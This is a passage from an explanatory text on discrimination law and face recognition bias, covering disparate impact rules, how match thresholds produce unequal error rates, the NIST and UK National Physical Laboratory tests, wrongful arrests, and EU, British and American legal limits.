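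Congress has still not changed the statutes. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, as the National Law Review notes, and the federal moves do not bind the courts, according to SHRM, an association of personnel managers. The law on lending is less certain because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the explicit disparate impact provision that Title VII has had since 1991. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether judges will accept the regulator's reading of the Act. Civil rights and community groups challenged the new rules in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October 2026, according to their lawyers' organisation (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). An earlier challenge was already before a court in Washington.

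Less discriminatory alternatives still matter in court for American employers, although federal agencies have largely stopped pressing for them. An employer that ignores its model's disparities faces less risk of federal enforcement than it did in 2024, but about the same risk of a lawsuit from a rejected applicant with strong statistical evidence.

### Justification in European law

European Union law has a similar rule against indirect discrimination. A neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An employer will therefore struggle to justify a model as necessary if a less harmful one would have served as well. Comparing the model with human decision-makers could help to show that it is an improvement, but not that the remaining disadvantage is necessary.

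EU law also limits fairness fixes. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a preference for women that left room to consider each man's circumstances. Automatically applying a lower threshold to women looks more like the rule the court rejected.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for companies that supply AI systems, including measures to detect, prevent and reduce bias in their data. Bambauer and Zarsky object that the Act sets no minimum levels for accuracy or bias and does not say which takes priority. Weerts's report for the Dutch human rights institute, which helps to oversee the Act, found that a fairness measure can give the size of a gap between men and women but cannot establish whether the employer had a good reason for it, which population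 to compare with, or how it affects the women who lose out. The institute concluded that a regulator may have to look beyond bias measurements. A customer's use of a model could therefore be unlawful even if the supplier's figures are good.

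## Face recognition: unequal errors, corrections and limits on use

Governments have restricted face recognition more than most other automated decisions, and bias is only one of their reasons. After learning in September 2024 that their national face search was biased, British police raised its match threshold. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut by three quarters the share of searches that produced a possible suspect, and the police reversed the change the next month.

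### From a photograph to a list of candidates

Suppose a detective has a picture of a burglar from a doorbell camera and wants a name. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes how face recognition software works. It finds the face in the picture and turns it into a template, a list of numbers much like the embeddings discussed earlier. It then compares this template with those of known people and gives each comparison a similarity score. Its network is trained to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and different templates for different people. The software lists the highest-scoring photographs, usually leaving out any below a threshold.

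A one-to-many search compares a face with a collection of known faces, called the gallery. Unlocking a phone is a one-to-one comparison, which is much easier because the system has only one stored face, the owner's, to match by mistake.

British police use face recognition in three ways. In retrospective search, they compare a picture from a past event with photographs taken in custody. In live recognition, they use street cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. In officer-initiated search, an officer photographs someone with a phone to check who they are.

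A search can miss a person who is in the gallery, or it can return someone else when the person is not there. The false positive rate here is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return somebody anyway. In a retrospective search for a burglar, a false positive harms the person wrongly picked from the gallery, not the burglar.

### Why one threshold gives unequal errors

Suppose face recognition software gives pairs of photographs of different people an average similarity score of 30 in group A and 35 in group B, perhaps because its network was trained on fewer faces like those in group B. Pairs of photographs of the same person average 95 in both groups. All these scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. The gallery holds 10,000 people from each group, and the software confuses people only with others in their own group.

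| | Threshold of 75 | Threshold of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| True matches found, both groups | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| False positive rate, group A | 3.3% | 0.02% |
| False positive rate, group B | 27% | 0.3% |

A difference of five points between the groups' average scores makes false positives eight times as common in group B, because only rare, extreme scores pass the threshold. Raising the threshold shrinks the gap between their false positive rates from 24 percentage points to less than 0.3, but increases the ratio from 8 to 15. A vendor could therefore cite the smaller gap as a success while a critic cites the larger ratio as a failure.

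Raising the threshold to 80 for group B alone would give both groups a false positive rate of 3.3%. But the software would then find only 93.3% of true matches in group B, and applying the threshold would require knowing the group of the unknown person in the picture.

False positives also become more likely as the gallery grows, because each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. With ten times as many people in the gallery and a threshold of 75, the false positive rate would rise to 29% in group A and 96% in group B.

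### Gender Shades and the NIST tests

Public concern about these differences grew after Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades* in 2018. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe to test three commercial systems that guess whether a face is male or female. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

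Raji and Buolamwini retested the three systems for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Errors had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and had also fallen overall, so the companies had not closed the gap by making the systems less accurate for other groups. Amazon's and Kairos's systems, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Publicity seems to have prompted the companies that Buolamwini and Gebru named to improve their systems.

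Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. NIST, the US standards institute, tests identification and began measuring differences between groups after *Gender Shades*, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms for NIST in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. In one-to-one comparisons, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for African and East Asian faces as for Eastern European ones. Many algorithms developed in China did not have this problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is part of the cause. In one-to-many searches of American police photographs, Black women had the highest false positive rates, but some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups.

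Large ratios persist in newer systems. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the software vendor CaraComp, cites a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the top-performing system as of March 2025. The system wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These groups are extremes, and the ratio can be huge even when both error rates are tiny. If the lower rate were one in 100 million comparisons, the higher one would be about one in 280,000. Even the higher rate would hardly matter for unlocking a phone, but it would matter a great deal in a search that compares one face with millions of others.

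### Testing the British police database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police search it about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the database's search software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 photographs, balanced by sex and ethnicity. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

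| | False positive rate, threshold 0.8 | True matches found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The figure for Black people combines very different rates for women and men. At 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate was also high for young adults, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 compared with 0.1% for those over 41.

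The gap is far too wide to be an accident of the sample, but these ratios are less exact than they look. White volunteers accounted for roughly 1,600 of the searches, so a rate of 0.04% means about one false match at most, and one more would have changed the ratio greatly. The searches for Black women used about ten photographs each of only 60 women, so one woman who resembles someone in the gallery may produce several false matches.

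Suppose police run 1,000 searches for white suspects and 1,000 for Black women. In each set, 400 suspects are in the gallery and the software finds 396 of them. The other 600 searches in each set should produce less than one false match for the white suspects and about 59 for the Black women. A match would then be wrong about 0.06% of the time for white suspects and 13% of the time for Black women, so an officer would need to treat a match for a Black woman with much more caution, even if the two results look the same.

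At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives for any group, but it missed 13% of true matches for Black people and 2% for Asian people. The correction had moved the disparity from false positives to missed matches. A missed match helps a suspect but can harm the victims of the crime. It can also harm the family of a missing person whom police are trying to identify.

### A threshold raised and lowered again

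In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to trace what police did with the findings. After the laboratory's early results, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month. At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match.

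Those percentages do not show how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 lost only about 8% of true matches, which would suggest that most of the lost leads were wrong if police images were as clear as most of the test photographs. But blurred street images get lower scores even when the match is right. Police could find out how many of the lost leads were correct by rerunning old searches in which they later confirmed the suspect's identity. They could also have kept the higher threshold for routine cases and allowed a lower one, with expert checks, for the most serious crimes.

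The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use. According to the department's summary, the software succeeds over 99% of the time at the operational setting when the right person is in the gallery. The laboratory measured 91.9% at a threshold of 0.9, so the operational threshold must be below 0.9, in the range where false positives can occur.

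The people responsible for oversight learned of the problem late. Ministers knew in October 2024, according to the parliamentary record *Police* (Parallel Parliament). The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it only in late November 2025, which its deputy commissioner called disappointing in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The public found out a week later.

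### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and found that, at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale, the software found everyone who was in the gallery and made no false matches. This is much better than the higher threshold on the old software, because police would not have to choose between missed suspects and false matches.

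Outside that range, accuracy differed between groups. At a threshold low enough to produce false positives in 5% of searches, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41. At a very high threshold, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

The software made no false matches in 3,914 searches, so its true false positive rate under the same conditions is probably below 0.1%. For Black women, with fewer than 600 searches, the rate could be as high as 0.5%. The real gallery is also about 100 times as large as the test gallery, and the laboratory warns that poor images can shift the scores enough to require a different threshold. The test is good evidence that Idemia's software is better than Cognitec's, but it does not support the department's later description of the new software as "without bias".

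In March 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) asked the home secretary whether police would have to use the settings that had tested well, and whether they were still using the old software outside a pilot. The Home Office had expected to bring in the new algorithm during 2026, but in November its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that forces could begin to adopt it in 2027.

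### How well people match faces

The Home Office's main defence of the old software is that trained staff check every result. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) compared people and machines in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. Participants looked at 20 difficult pairs of photographs and judged whether each pair showed the same person. The typical professional face examiner scored 0.93 on AUC, the ranking measure from the chest X-ray studies. The typical student scored 0.68 and the best algorithm 0.96. Combining one examiner's judgement with the algorithm's output worked better than combining the judgements of two examiners.

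Choosing from a list of lookalikes is harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of candidate matches from a passport system. Students got more than half of the lists of adult faces wrong, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate, so experience alone appears to be a poor substitute for expert training.

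People also recognise faces of their own race more accurately. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001), a meta-analysis, found that participants were 1.56 times as likely to claim wrongly that they had seen a face before if the person was of another race. Human checks could therefore add errors in the same direction as the software's, particularly in a mostly white police force. A memory test and a gallery search are too different to compare directly, but this ratio is much smaller than those for the old police software.

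Eyewitnesses are a weak alternative to face recognition. The Innocence Project, an American legal charity, has found mistaken eyewitness identifications in roughly seven in ten convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. These cases are not a random sample of trials, but they show that giving up face recognition would not remove misidentification from police work.

An eyewitness is also a poor check on the software. A search of 19 million faces returns the people who look most like the burglar, so an innocent candidate will resemble him closely, and a witness or officer who confirms the resemblance adds little evidence. In Detroit in 2020, software linked Robert Williams's driving licence photograph to a blurred image of a watch thief. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked Williams from a set of photographs, and police arrested him. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit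 agreed not to make arrests based only on a face search, or on a photographic line-up that follows a face search without independent evidence.

### What inspectors found

Something similar happened in England in January 2026, when police arrested a man named Choudhury for a burglary about 100 miles away. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Thames Valley Police later admitted that bias in the technology might have led to the arrest. But the force denied racial profiling on the grounds that its officers had assessed the images themselves, although they had looked at Choudhury only because the software suggested him.

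The police inspectorate for England and Wales published a report on retrospective facial recognition searches in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead. Some acted without enough other evidence, and in a small number of cases this led to inappropriate action. Staff had searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several people. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so the people in them could still come up as suspects. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

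CaraComp's summary of the same report adds that forces did not always record their searches. Without a record, nobody can work out why a person became a suspect or count the mistakes. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

The inspectorate had earlier encouraged police to use face recognition more. According to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, it recommended that forces search the available databases for any image they have before closing an investigation. The advice makes sense if officers check the results properly, but it also exposes more people to the failures the inspectors later found.

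### Corrections that need more faces

A common remedy for unequal accuracy is to collect images of more varied faces and train the software on them. In 2019 IBM released *Diversity in Faces*, a set of about a million photographs meant to help researchers reduce bias. IBM had taken them from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and NBC News reported that people in the pictures had not agreed to this use. The same year, the New York Daily News reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had targeted homeless people and people with darker skin, sometimes without explaining what the scans were for. Google suspended the work.

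In both cases, the groups that the correction was supposed to help gave up some of their privacy for it. Developers can avoid this harm by getting volunteers' informed consent, as the British laboratory did, and by paying people properly, but such collections are smaller and more expensive.

More accurate software can also lead police to scan more people. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) covers figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Officers in South Wales used their phones to scan the faces of 257 adults and 14 children in 2025. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with 11% of people arrested and about 7% of the population. Even if the software had the same false positive rate for everyone, a resident from an ethnic minority would be about four times as likely as a white resident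 to be falsely matched, because officers scan ethnic minority residents about four times as often.

### The police case

Police and ministers argue that face recognition catches dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss. London's Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras in Croydon between October 2025 and March 2026. The Home Office reports that the cameras led to 173 arrests, including people wanted for rape and kidnap, and that crime in the area fell 10.5% compared with the previous year. The arrests are solid evidence of a benefit, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence because the Home Office gives no comparison with similar areas without cameras.

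Live systems also make few mistakes in proportion to the number of faces they scan. POST reports that the Metropolitan Police's live cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, 10 of them false. That is 0.0003% of the faces scanned (the false positive rate) and about 0.5% of alerts (the false discovery rate). Both are low, but the second is more useful to someone an officer has just stopped. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, spent 30 minutes proving who he was after a false alert in London.

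Low error rates depend on the settings here too. The Metropolitan Police have used a threshold of 0.6 for live recognition. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*, testing of the force's software found a statistically significant imbalance between groups at a threshold of 0.58 or 0.56. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems.

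Gikay (2026), an academic who responded to the British government's consultation, argues that police face recognition has shown clear benefits and opposes a blanket ban. In Home Office research, 64% of people supported police use of the technology and 11% opposed it. But majority support does not resolve the objections of a minority group that officers scan more often, and people may support using it to find a kidnapper without supporting scans of everyone at a protest.

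### What the European Union forbids

The EU's AI Act has banned several uses of biometrics since February 2025. Police may use live face recognition in public places only to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country that wants to allow these uses must pass its own law. Police then need approval from a court or independent authority before each use, although in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours.

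The Act's preamble gives reasons besides accuracy for restricting live recognition. Live recognition can affect the private lives of a large part of the population, make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining demonstrations. The preamble also mentions biased results, but fixing those would not address the other reasons. Searches of recorded images interfere with fewer people going about their day, and the Act treats them as high-risk instead of banning them.

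The Act also bans companies from building face recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It bans systems that use faces or other biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. Developers may still label lawfully collected photographs by group, which they need to do to measure unequal errors.

The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites doubts about the technology's scientific basis, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. A frown can mean concentration, so software trained on more frowns still could not show an employer who is unhappy. Workers and pupils are also poorly placed to refuse. The ban rests partly on the claim that the software measures the wrong thing, and equal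 error rates between groups would not fix that.

### British law and the planned changes

Britain has no statute specifically for police face recognition, so police rely on common law, data protection and human rights legislation, and official guidance. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live recognition unlawfully. The force had left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. A British force therefore already has a legal duty to investigate bias, even if the supplier is reluctant to reveal how its software works.

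On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new law that would require independent tests for bias and limit live face recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a police force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies, and shops would get a separate code.

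William Webster, who oversees police biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he said the government had not explained how police would show that a use is necessary and proportionate, who would decide whether a technology is acceptable, or whether the watchdog would have enough money. A requirement to test for bias would not have prevented the problem with the police database, because the Home Office had commissioned a good test and police then chose a threshold with more bias. A useful law would have to control the threshold as well as require testing.

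Police use of live face recognition is spreading in England and Wales before the law to govern it exists. Thirteen of the 43 forces used it in March 2026, and the government is paying for more camera vans. The human rights committee asked whether wider use should wait for the new rules.

### American bans and phone scans

Most American limits on face recognition are local. San Francisco banned city departments from using it in 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. Supporters of the bans cited racial bias and the danger of constant surveillance. But a local ban can move the searches elsewhere. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

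City bans also do not bind federal agents. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that immigration officers were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces and look up their identity and immigration status. According to a government document the site obtained, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years. Congressman Bennie Thompson said officials had told his committee that agents could treat a match as definitive and ignore a birth certificate. Such a policy removes the main protection against a false match, the chance to present better evidence.

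Some critics would therefore bar police from using the technology, however accurate it became. Guariglia (2025) sets out this position in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. A perfect system would prevent arrests like Williams's, but greater accuracy would also make governments better able to identify everyone at a demonstration or outside a clinic.

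In a letter to the Home Office that appears in Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026), British rights groups asked instead for strict legal limits. That approach fits the evidence better for retrospective searches, where a picture from a serious crime gives police a specific reason to look for one person. Live cameras are harder to justify because they scan thousands of people whom nobody suspects. Even if error rates were equal, whether that is acceptable would still depend on who is on the watchlist, what police do with the scans and whether people can avoid the cameras.
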